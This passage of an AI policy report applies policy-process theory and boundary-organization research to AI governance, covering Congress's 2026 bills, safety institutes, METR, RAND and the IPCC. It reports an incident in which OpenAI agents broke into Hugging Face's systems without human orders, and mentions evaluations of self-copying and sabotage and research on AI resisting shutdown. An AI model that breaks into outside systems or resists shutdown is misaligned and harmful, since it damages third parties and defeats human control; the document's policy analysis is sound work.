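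*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provided the first substantial data. Schiff coded each paragraph of 63 AI policy documents, about 2,300 pages, for the problems, solutions, events and indicators it mentioned. The US government had published the documents between 2016 and 2020 and listed them on its AI website. He wanted to know whether the government treated AI in the traditional way, as a source of growth and national power, or gave priority to its social and ethical effects.

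Fifty-seven of the 63 documents discussed AI in ethical terms at some point, nearly as many as the 59 that discussed innovation. But about 96 percent of the focusing events they mentioned were of the traditional kind, such as technical breakthroughs or moves by rival countries, and only 10 documents mentioned even one scandal, disaster or protest. Wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, crashes of self-driving cars, and the well-publicized warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk barely appeared. Schiff suggests that ethical concerns led to few concrete measures partly because they failed Kingdon's criteria. Privacy concerns did better because people thought engineers could fix them, while proposals to reduce inequality conflicted with what American officials found acceptable.

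Schiff did all the coding for the study himself, so it is unknown how far a second reader would have agreed. He used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's, and nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, which may write about scandals less than legislators talk about them. The study also can't explain why any given analysis failed. But it does show that, in the years after *Superintelligence* and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, federal agencies wrote thousands of paragraphs about AI with little reference to things going wrong.

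ChatGPT's release in November 2022 opened a policy window, and organizations worried about advanced AI moved quickly to use it. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, by the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024), judged the results poor and argued that the window had been too small for their ambitions. SB 1047 had failed, President Biden's executive order was in danger, and the EU's AI Act had passed but had used up much goodwill. Leicht blamed the attempt to regulate capabilities that did not yet exist. He argued that such rules impose costs immediately and bring benefits later, if at all, so advocates have to describe dire scenarios to justify them. When those scenarios don't occur when predicted, officials become harder to persuade. The opponents of SB 1047 had also organized, and would not need to start from scratch next time.

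Leicht thought advocates should have put more effort into the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test models, which had attracted expertise and few enemies. Later events only partly support this argument. He was right about the executive order, which President Trump revoked seven weeks later, but the American institute was not much safer. The new administration restructured it and narrowed its mission. California's SB 53, signed less than a year after he wrote, also suggests that the effort behind SB 1047 had not been wasted. Leicht's article is one informed person's judgement, and he said that it depended on AI risks growing without a sudden jump. In that case, he expected medium-sized harms to raise awareness without the help of advocates.

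### Preparing for a crisis

Others concluded that advocates should have their proposals ready before the next window opens. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued this in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by the London think tank Chatham House. They think binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible in normal times, because the United States and China each put national advantage first, but that a crisis might briefly make it possible. They compared the responses to three earlier crises, using interviews and published sources.

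After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Every major economy had suffered, experts broadly understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. It led to reforms in Britain but very little internationally, because no international body was responsible for such attacks. COVID-19 killed millions of people but produced almost no lasting international arrangements. The origin of the virus was disputed, expertise became partisan, and governments blamed each other.

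Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from this that crises mostly speed up existing institutions and seldom create new ones. They recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties and agreements, with the main obligations settled in advance and the details left for officials to adjust. Their best example is an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases used in refrigeration. A draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment at Kigali in 2016.

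*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a Substack essay by gabsherm, applies the same idea to Congress through three cases. The first is the 2008 bank rescue, which began from a three-page Treasury proposal. The second is the surveillance powers that Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Officials had wanted many of those powers for years. The third is a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. It drew heavily on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack came to light in December 2020.

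In all three cases, as gabsherm admits, the proposals came from inside government, so they are poor evidence for outside advocates, who may write an excellent draft and still not know anyone who will use it. The essay offers its argument as a hypothesis for later posts to test. Chatham House's evidence is also thin on this point. Its three crises, chosen for their variety, can illustrate the value of preparation but can't show how often prepared proposals go nowhere. The HFC draft went unused for years, and many others presumably remain unused. A later section discusses this problem.

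### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 came close to a natural test of the theory. AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had ordered them to. The breach met most of Birkland's conditions because it was sudden, harmed an identifiable victim, and suggested that something worse could follow. It was less clearly rare, since it was one of a series of incidents that summer. Not everyone learned the facts at once, either. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley was still citing "new, disturbing evidence" in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September.

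Congress reacted quickly. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The press immediately linked the bill to the breach. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) opened with the breach and presented the bill as Congress's response.

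A second wave came in September:

- Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, which ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) took as a sign of growing concern about AI escaping human control.
- Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a safety bill within a week.
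- Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- OpenAI itself called for mandatory rules.
- Advocacy groups mobilized, as Birkland would have expected. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, published on 16 September, it and more than a dozen other groups demanded binding standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and no weakening of state laws.

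On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) described Hawley's case for making developers liable ("if you break it, you pay for it") and a split among senators over whether slowing AI would hand the lead to China. Outside experts had material ready. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), published the day before the hearing for the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, urged Congress to look for systemic failures and use them as a basis for regulation. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also wrote a brief on the incident.

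Very little of this became law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. By early December, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it for regulating the most advanced AI.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal AI bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers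 liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The breach helped move AI from a general concern to the subject of detailed bills, but nobody had yet assembled a majority. Under later scholars' distinction between the two stages of coupling, this is successful agenda-setting followed, so far, by no decision. Five months is also a short time. Congress took about 15 months after SolarWinds to pass the law on reporting cyberattacks, and another serious attack, on the Colonial Pipeline, happened in between.

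Counting only statutes understates what changed. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration was already doing. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force had told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The executive branch, which could act without a legislative majority, had gone further than Congress.

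### How old were the ideas?

If Kingdon was right, the bills of 2026 should contain few new ideas. The table compares their main provisions with earlier versions.

| Provision | Bill in 2026 | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 required it in 2024; Wilkinson and colleagues recommended shutdown protocols in March 2026 |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in July 2023; Hawley and Blumenthal put it in a framework that September |
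| Evaluation by independent private bodies | MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Jack Clark and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators in 2019 |
| Testing by government staff | SAFE AI Act | Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for an Energy Department testing programme in 2025 |
| Liability for harm to outsiders | SAFE AI Act | The legal scholar Matthew Scherer had argued by 2016 that tort law could encourage safer AI, as Perry and Uuk note |
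| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI Act | Bill Joy, a computer scientist, called for a halt to some research in 2000; an open letter asked for a six-month pause in 2023 |

Almost everything predates the breach. The FRONTIER Act is the best-documented case, because a text existed beforehand. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had released a draft framework by 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House received the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day as the kill switch bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced its audits and transparency reports to an earlier and broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors may have planned to introduce it that week anyway. If so, the breach improved the bill's reception but did not cause its introduction.

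The last row of the table is a partial exception because the legal language was new. People had worried for decades about AI that improves itself, which is the main subject of *AI 2027*. But Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to address the problem directly, with provisions that could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research.

It is much harder to show which analyses the provisions came from. Almost anyone would think of an off switch on hearing that a machine is out of control, so its presence in a bill is weak evidence of what the sponsors had read. The technical literature, which goes back to at least 2015, is mostly about the harder problem of building an AI system that does not resist being turned off. As with compute thresholds, the simplest part of the idea spread furthest. The kill switch bill requires developers to keep the ability to turn a system off,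 but a system able to break into other companies' computers might also be able to copy itself out of reach.

Hawley's inquiry is a clearer case of uptake. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that he used recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen it. The warnings made the breach look like more than an ordinary hack, and seemed less speculative because of it. Weiss would probably have called this political use, because Hawley had criticized the AI companies for years. Hawley also acted as a problem broker, with the breach as his focusing event.

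The proposed terms changed more than the ideas did. The June draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws, which had been one of the demands in the ARI letter. The breach or the letter may have led to this change, but further incidents, whistleblowers' accounts and an election that gave the Democrats control of Congress from January 2027 also came between June and December, and any of these could have had the same effect.

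Companies can also use policy windows. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could "slam" the window shut by forestalling stronger rules. Kingdon's account supports this worry, since windows often close once officials feel they have dealt with a problem. A less suspicious reader might think a modest bill with a chance of passing was worth more than a strong one with none. Anthropic also had the access to put a finished text in front of lawmakers while they were interested, which gabsherm thinks outside advocates lack.

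### Does the theory fit everything?

The events of 2026 fit Kingdon's theory easily, perhaps too easily, because the theory can't be proved wrong as long as people identify windows by looking at what happened afterwards. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act in 2027, a follower of Kingdon can say that the window stayed open and the streams came together, and if Congress passes nothing, that the window closed. They can also date the window's opening to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the June draft, the July breach, or the election.

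Paul Cairney and Michael Jones made a related complaint in 2016. They argued that Kingdon's concepts are so general that scholars can apply them to nearly any country or policy, and that many do so without engaging with the theory in depth or adding to it. A companion review led by Jones found 311 applications published between 2000 and 2013, the great majority of them qualitative. Most such studies describe one policy in Kingdon's terms, which shows only that those terms are convenient.

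Critics have also questioned whether the streams are independent. In AI policy they overlap. Jack Clark, for example, belongs to all three because he has warned about AI risks, proposed ways to regulate them and represented a company before Congress. Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a conceptual device, and that the streams need only flow "as if" they were independent. This answers the objection but makes the theory less useful, because an assumption that no evidence can contradict doesn't help to predict anything.

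Their better reply is to state hypotheses that could turn out false. They expect a democratic government to act when it sees a problem as a threat to its re-election. Their 2022 paper extends the theory to autocracies, where officials can hide bad news. It predicts that people will be more willing to raise a problem with the leadership if earlier government policy did not cause it, and if the leader has delegated that policy area and so can blame someone else. One could check this in China by comparing how officials reported AI failures at private companies and at state projects.

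The re-election hypothesis could fail in the United States quite soon. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their publication, *Transformer*, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. If politicians of both parties come to believe that they could lose the 2028 election over AI and Congress still does nothing, that would count against the hypothesis. Its defenders could say that the politicians did not feel threatened, so somebody would need to measure their sense of threat separately and in advance. Kingdon's criteria would also need to be measured in advance. Specialists could rate the provisions of the three bills now for feasibility, cost and acceptability, and in two years anyone could check whether the highly rated ones had done better.

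Two rival theories emphasize different causes of policy change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory holds that policy barely moves for long periods, because a small group of insiders controls each subject, and then changes a great deal at once when the subject acquires a new image and moves to new venues. In this view, what matters about 2026 is that AI went from being an innovation issue to a security issue, and that the argument spread to a homeland security subcommittee and to a California court, where, as Liu reports, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the breach on 29 September. The theory predicts that if change comes it will be large, but it doesn't predict when it will come or what it will contain. The advocacy coalition framework, developed by Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, divides a policy field into alliances held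 together by shared beliefs, which change slowly over a decade or more. A shock like the breach matters because it gives one side more resources and allies, though it changes few people's minds. This is consistent with how the senators heard the same testimony about rogue agents and still disagreed about China. If the framework is right, an AI risk analysis will mostly help people who were already worried make their case, and its uptake will depend on whether they win power.

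## Organizations that work between research and government

In Kingdon's theory, someone has to bring a proposal to an official while a policy window is open. Many researchers know nobody who could do that, and an official who receives a report from a stranger can't easily tell whether to trust it. Some organizations, which scholars of science policy call boundary organizations, exist largely to deal with these problems. In AI, the candidates include government institutes that test models, nonprofit evaluators and think tanks.

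### Boundary-work

The name comes from the sociological term "boundary-work." Philosophers had long tried to define what separates science from other activities. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists draw that line in public, which he called boundary-work, and found that they put it in different places depending on whom they are arguing with.

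One of Gieryn's examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted more public support for science. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when his rivals were clergymen, but as abstract and pure when they were engineers, who were getting the credit for steam engines and telegraphs. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences did something similar in 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to restrict publishing research that might help the Soviet military. The panel replied that universities did basic research, which accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. Elsewhere in its report, it reminded the government that American technology depended on this research and that federal funding for it had levelled off. Gieryn did not accuse anyone of bad faith, because science is both pure and applied.

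Thomas Gieryn found that professions use boundary-work, which means drawing lines between science and non-science, to expand into a rival's territory, to shut out competitors as amateurs or cranks, and to protect themselves from outside control. People do the same in arguments about AI. A critic who dismisses *AI 2027* as science fiction is shutting out a competitor. A government institute that says it only tests models, and does not regulate them, is protecting its relationship with the companies that own them.

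### Guston's three criteria

Sheila Jasanoff's later work on scientists who advise regulators found that policymaking could go better when the line between science and politics was blurred than when everyone tried to keep it sharp. Guston (2001) accepted this in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, but worried that if anyone could move the line, science might become politicized or politics might imitate science. He thought certain organizations could keep the line reasonably stable.

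He had introduced the idea two years earlier. Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, used the Office of Technology Transfer, which handled patents and licences at the National Institutes of Health, as his case. The clearest statement of his criteria is in a workshop report, Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*:

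- The organization gives both sides something to work with. This may be a "boundary object", which each side can use for its own purposes. A scientist can use a patent to show that she made a discovery first, and a politician can count patents to see whether research money was well spent. It may also be a "standardized package", such as a model contract for joint research, which changes how both sides work.
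- People from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate between them.
- The organization answers separately to each side.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. Guston took it from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) but can't fully observe what the agent knows or does. A boundary organization is an agent with two principals, and it survives by satisfying both. The workshop report's best example is the American county extension agent, who passes agricultural research on to farmers. The state's agricultural college employs the agent, but an elected local committee helps set the agent's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing, so both the scientists and the farmers have real power over the agent.

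Guston and colleagues proposed that such organizations make it easier for useful knowledge to pass between science and policy. They described the workshop as a way to find out whether the idea was plausible, not as a formal test.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Guston and colleagues used the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to explain why answering to two principals should make an organization stable. Congress created OTA in 1972, after members had complained that they depended on the executive branch for expertise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its governing board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and a non-voting director. Most requests for studies came from committee chairs or the board, and OTA's reports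 set out options without recommending one.

Guston and colleagues argued that the need to satisfy both parties had pushed OTA towards neutrality. Its staff dealt with partisan differences within each study and produced work that either party could use. OTA is a slightly awkward example because its two principals were Democrats and Republicans, not politicians and scientists. Scientists had much less control over it. OTA consulted them widely, but its outside advisory council reviewed its work only when the board asked.

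Not everyone thought OTA was neutral. Senator Jesse Helms called its studies of President Reagan's planned missile shield "pernicious and distorted". Both supporters and critics complained that it was slow. Some reports took 18 months or more, by which time Congress had already decided.

In 1995, with a new Republican majority seeking savings, the House voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service with a budget of $15 million. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that July that a Senate attempt to save the office had failed by 54 votes to 45, and that negotiators from the two chambers had then agreed to close it. *In Memoriam* (1995), a tribute by Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican who had tried to rescue the office, gave its closing date as 29 September. The Los Angeles Times (1995) put the saving at $22 million a year and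 the job losses at 200.

Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that cut the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) funding, conceded that it had "done a good job" but said that other agencies could do the same work. The Government Accountability Office, which eventually took over the function, produced just 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. John Gibbons, who had run OTA for 14 years, told a reporter, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one" (quoted in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*).

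Gibbons's remark is a problem for Guston's theory, because an organization that both parties find useful may still have nobody willing to use political influence to defend it. Five years after OTA closed, Guston and colleagues described it as a sacrifice to fiscal discipline. They could fairly add that it had lasted 23 years and that few small agencies are safe from a congressional majority determined to cut Congress's own budget first. But Guston's explanation of OTA's stability would be more convincing if it also predicted when that stability would end.

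### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Two participants in the workshop, David Cash and William Clark, went on to study the information that such organizations produce. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argued that people use information only if they find it credible, salient and legitimate enough. Information is credible if users think it is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and took account of their interests. Users make all three judgements, so a state agency may find a report credible while a farmer does not.

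They compared cases in four areas:

- Groundwater in the US Great Plains: In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping. Federal and university scientists built the model and subjected it to peer review, while a local water manager and an extension agent coordinated the work. Some Texas water districts above the same aquifer had no such intermediaries. By the late 1990s they wanted to limit pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their own voters.
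- El Niño forecasts: A centre in the Pacific islands met regularly with water managers and emergency officials, and adjusted its forecasts to their needs. Southern Africa had no equivalent, and farmers there got forecasts late and often did not know how to interpret them.
- Crop breeding: Plant scientists in an international research network had kept farmers out of their trials, to keep the experiments standardized. The resulting varieties often lacked the taste or storage qualities that farmers wanted. The network's maize and wheat centre in Mexico was experimenting with ways to involve farmers in breeding.
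- North Atlantic fisheries: Canadian estimates of cod stocks used catch data from offshore fleets but had no way to include the falling catches of inshore fishermen, who disputed the result and thought the process unfair. The stocks off Newfoundland later collapsed.

Cash and colleagues concluded that an assessment must meet a threshold on each of the three qualities, and that doing very well on two does not make up for failing on the third. An international assessment of biodiversity, for example, had little effect because it answered questions that the governments it was written for were not asking. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, at first put most of its effort into credibility, and developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.

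Strengthening one quality can also weaken another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful, but outsiders may suspect that politics has biased the science. Keeping officials out may protect the scientists' credibility but lead them to answer questions nobody has. *Frontier AI Regulation* involved a similar trade-off. Its co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind knew a lot about advanced models, which made the paper more credible on technical matters, but people who distrust the industry could object to companies helping to design their own regulation.

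The best-known version of the argument, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), holds that effective systems manage these tensions through communication, translation and mediation. Communication means that researchers and users talk repeatedly, starting before the research is finished. Translation means putting what each side says into terms the other can use. Forecasters in southern Africa struggled to do this with probabilities, whereas the Pacific centre used its regular meetings to explain its forecasts and hear which kinds people found most useful. Mediation means settling conflicts over who decides what. In Nebraska, the intermediaries let farmers influence the questions but left scientists in control of the methods, which did much to resolve the trade-off between salience and credibility.

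### Do the AI bodies meet Guston's criteria?

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does well on the first two criteria. Its predecessor started in 2023 with £100 million of public money. Its open-source testing software, Inspect, is close to a standardized package because it lets companies and outside researchers run tests in much the same way as the government. Its staff include civil servants and researchers who came from universities and AI companies.

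The institute does not clearly meet the third criterion, because it answers to a minister. Scientists can criticize its work or refuse to join it, but no body of scientists has a say in hiring its director. The companies have some informal influence, since the institute has tested their models under voluntary agreements that they could decline to renew.

An institute with one real principal can change direction when that principal does. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its research on loss of control. The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and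 told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks. Taken literally, that means risks someone can show in a test today, which makes it hard for the centre to use an analysis like *Frontier AI Regulation*, which was about models that might become dangerous later.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that promoted an early version of the companies' safety policies, works mostly between researchers and companies. Its best-known boundary object is a March 2025 graph of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Researchers argue about the method, an official can grasp the graph in a minute, and *AI 2027* used it in its forecasts. METR also meets the second criterion, because company staff supply models and information for its evaluations.

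But no government appoints METR's directors or can order it to do a study. It is funded by donations and has not charged companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In practice, the companies have more control over its work than governments do, as METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5 model showed in August 2025. OpenAI had shared confidential information, including access to the model's written reasoning, and METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. This is a clear example of the trade-off between credibility and legitimacy, because the access let METR say more about the model, while the approval requirement gave readers a new reason to wonder what it had left out.

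METR is best at assessing risks that it can turn into scored tasks. Its GPT-5 report covered whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, copy itself and survive without human help, or sabotage its developers. METR mostly leaves it to others to assess whether models could help terrorists and ordinary criminals.

RAND has the best claim to meeting all three criteria. In 2024 it published a scale of five security levels for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against thieves ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. Google DeepMind used the scale in its 2025 safety framework, and an official could use it to ask a company whether a foreign intelligence service could steal its model. RAND's staff work closely with officials and supplied draft text for President Biden's executive order. Federal agencies fund most of RAND's research and can withdraw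 that funding, and reviewers can hold up a study that doesn't meet RAND's research standards.

RAND's AI work has also received large grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe. Critics of the executive order asked whether RAND was serving the government or the foundation. But money from outside government also lets RAND study a wider range of questions. Agencies usually pay for answers to questions they already have, which in AI tend to concern weapons, theft and competition with China. In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which few agencies would have thought to commission. GovAI, the research group where *Frontier AI Regulation*'s lead author works, has no government client with comparable influence over it, so it relies more on its authors' contacts.

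*Gradual Disempowerment* would be hard for any of these bodies to pass on to government. The risk it describes can't be found by testing a model, involves no attacker, and isn't any agency's responsibility. The closest work by any of these bodies is probably the British institute's research on people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Their tendency to favour security risks may be one reason the officials CeSIA met worried only about cyberattacks, although the news about Claude Mythos would have drawn attention to cyberattacks anyway.

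### Can more science make a dispute worse?

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argued that research often makes a political dispute harder to settle, because the world is complicated enough for each side to find sound facts in its favour. He called this an "excess of objectivity". His argument casts doubt on the assumption behind everything discussed so far, that officials would decide better if they had more science from people they trusted.

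Sarewitz used the US presidential election of 2000 as a comparison. The certified result in Florida gave George W. Bush a lead of 537 votes, but more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show no vote or too many. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* later found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots one accepted. Sarewitz imagined handing the problem to a team of statisticians, psychologists and engineers, and concluded that they would have kept finding new things to disagree about. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true count.

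Scientists' training can divide them too. In 2001 a microbial ecologist and his graduate student reported that genes from engineered maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Their harshest scientific critics were people who engineered plants, who thought the laboratory methods were poor. Ecologists who studied how genes spread were more forgiving, because the paper had raised a question they thought important. Sarewitz concluded that people have to settle disputes about values through politics before science can help much.

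AI research already has an excess of objectivity. Four months after publishing a graph showing that AI systems could complete increasingly long tasks, METR published an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Someone alarmed by AI progress could cite the first result and a sceptic the second. Both results could be right, since the first measures what AI systems can do alone on well-defined tasks and the second measured how much they helped experts in early 2025.

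Sarewitz's argument is strongest when people want different things. Hardly anyone wants an AI model to help a terrorist make a pathogen, so testing for that ability might settle whether a model is dangerous, provided everyone agrees beforehand what result would count as dangerous. The companies' safety frameworks are supposed to set these thresholds in advance. People then disagree about where the thresholds should be, and Sarewitz's argument seems to apply to that dispute. The companies mostly set the thresholds themselves, and no court or election has given them the authority that the Supreme Court had in Florida's 2000 election dispute.

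### Can anyone measure the three qualities?

Cash and colleagues admit that they can't say how much credibility, salience or legitimacy is enough. They write that their point is "not where the thresholds are, but simply that they exist". This gives the theory the same weakness as Weiss's enlightenment model. If officials ignore a report, a defender of the theory can always say afterwards that the report fell below one of the thresholds.

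The comparison between Nebraska and Texas is more informative, because the districts shared an aquifer and differed in whether they had intermediaries. But they also differed in other ways. For example, Texas law gives landowners much stronger rights to the water under their land, which would make pumping limits harder to adopt no matter how good the model was.

Researchers could do better by asking intended users to rate a report before anyone knows what they will do with it. Some of the qualities can also be measured indirectly, for example by the number of months between a request and its answer, or by who sat on the committee that chose the questions. Cash's research on the High Plains, which included more than 80 interviews and a survey of 220 county agents, shows that such data can be collected. An AI institute could collect it from the officials who receive its reports.

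### Depending on the companies

An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get early access to the company's next model. Even if the evaluator changes none of its findings, this risk can damage its legitimacy, which depends on what outsiders believe about the process.

The Health Effects Institute, another case in the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, suggests that an organization can depend on an industry without being ruined by it. In 1977 Congress required car makers to show that their products did not threaten public health, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust the industry's research. An executive at an engine maker and an EPA official persuaded both sides to pay equally for an independent institute, at about $3 million each. The sponsors approve the members of its board, which then acts independently and approves the researchers. A separate committee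 reviews every study and publishes its criticisms along with the results.

The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute in 1993 and found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The institute had apparently given up some salience to gain credibility. Still, both the regulator and the regulated parties continued to fund it.

The AI evaluators are in a weaker position than the Health Effects Institute was. The car makers had a legal duty to meet and needed someone whose findings the EPA would accept, whereas an AI company can often turn away an evaluator it dislikes. The White House's instruction to hire outside auditors makes it harder for a company to have no evaluator at all. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays is less independent than the Health Effects Institute was, and arguably less independent than METR is now.

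## Expert assessment panels: from the IPCC to the AI panels

An official who distrusts any single evaluator or think tank may still trust a large group of scientists who have had to agree with each other. Scientific assessments, which are organized expert reviews of existing research written for decision-makers, are based on this idea. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. Two bodies now do similar work on AI, which gives AI risk analyses another way to reach governments. A minister who would never read *Gradual Disempowerment* might read a summary by 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed. But the experts decide which claims to pass on, and they usually reword them.

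### How the IPCC works

The IPCC does no research of its own. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) describes how its 195 member governments control both the start and the end of a report. They decide to produce it, elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work, approve the outline and nominate authors. The unpaid authors read the published research and write a draft. Outside experts comment on the draft, the authors revise it, and then experts and governments comment on the new version.

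At the end, delegates and leading authors meet for about a week to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Any delegation can object to a sentence, and the meeting continues until none does. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. As Hughes and colleagues note, governments have reworded and removed passages at this stage, and accounts of the manoeuvring have reached the press. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments thought their rivals would use in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, whose wording governments do not negotiate, but far fewer officials read it.

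The whole cycle takes six to seven years, but a government that has approved every sentence of a summary finds it awkward to dispute the science later.

### What the IPCC has changed

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common starting point for negotiating the climate convention they signed in 1992. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming is a clearer case of instrumental use. Governments requested the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and it found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Within days of its publication in October 2018, the British government asked its climate advisers whether the national target should change, and in June 2019 it put net zero by 2050 into law.

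Even here the IPCC may not deserve all the credit. Governments asked for the report because they were already interested in 1.5°C, and school strikes and street protests were pushing British politicians in the same direction in the spring of 2019. The IPCC has strongly influenced what governments say about climate change and what targets they set, but its effect on emissions is much harder to see. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by well over half since 1990, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the IPCC.

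The IPCC is also an unusual case. The Global Environmental Assessment project, a Harvard research programme, compared it with assessments of acid rain, biodiversity, toxic chemicals and other subjects. The project's main book, *Global Environmental Assessments* (Mitchell, Clark and colleagues, 2006), concluded that most assessments have little effect and a few have a great deal. Influence usually came slowly, through changes in who took part in a debate and how they described the problem. It also varied by audience. Many experts and officials in India distrusted early climate assessments that scientists from rich countries had dominated, while European governments relied on them.

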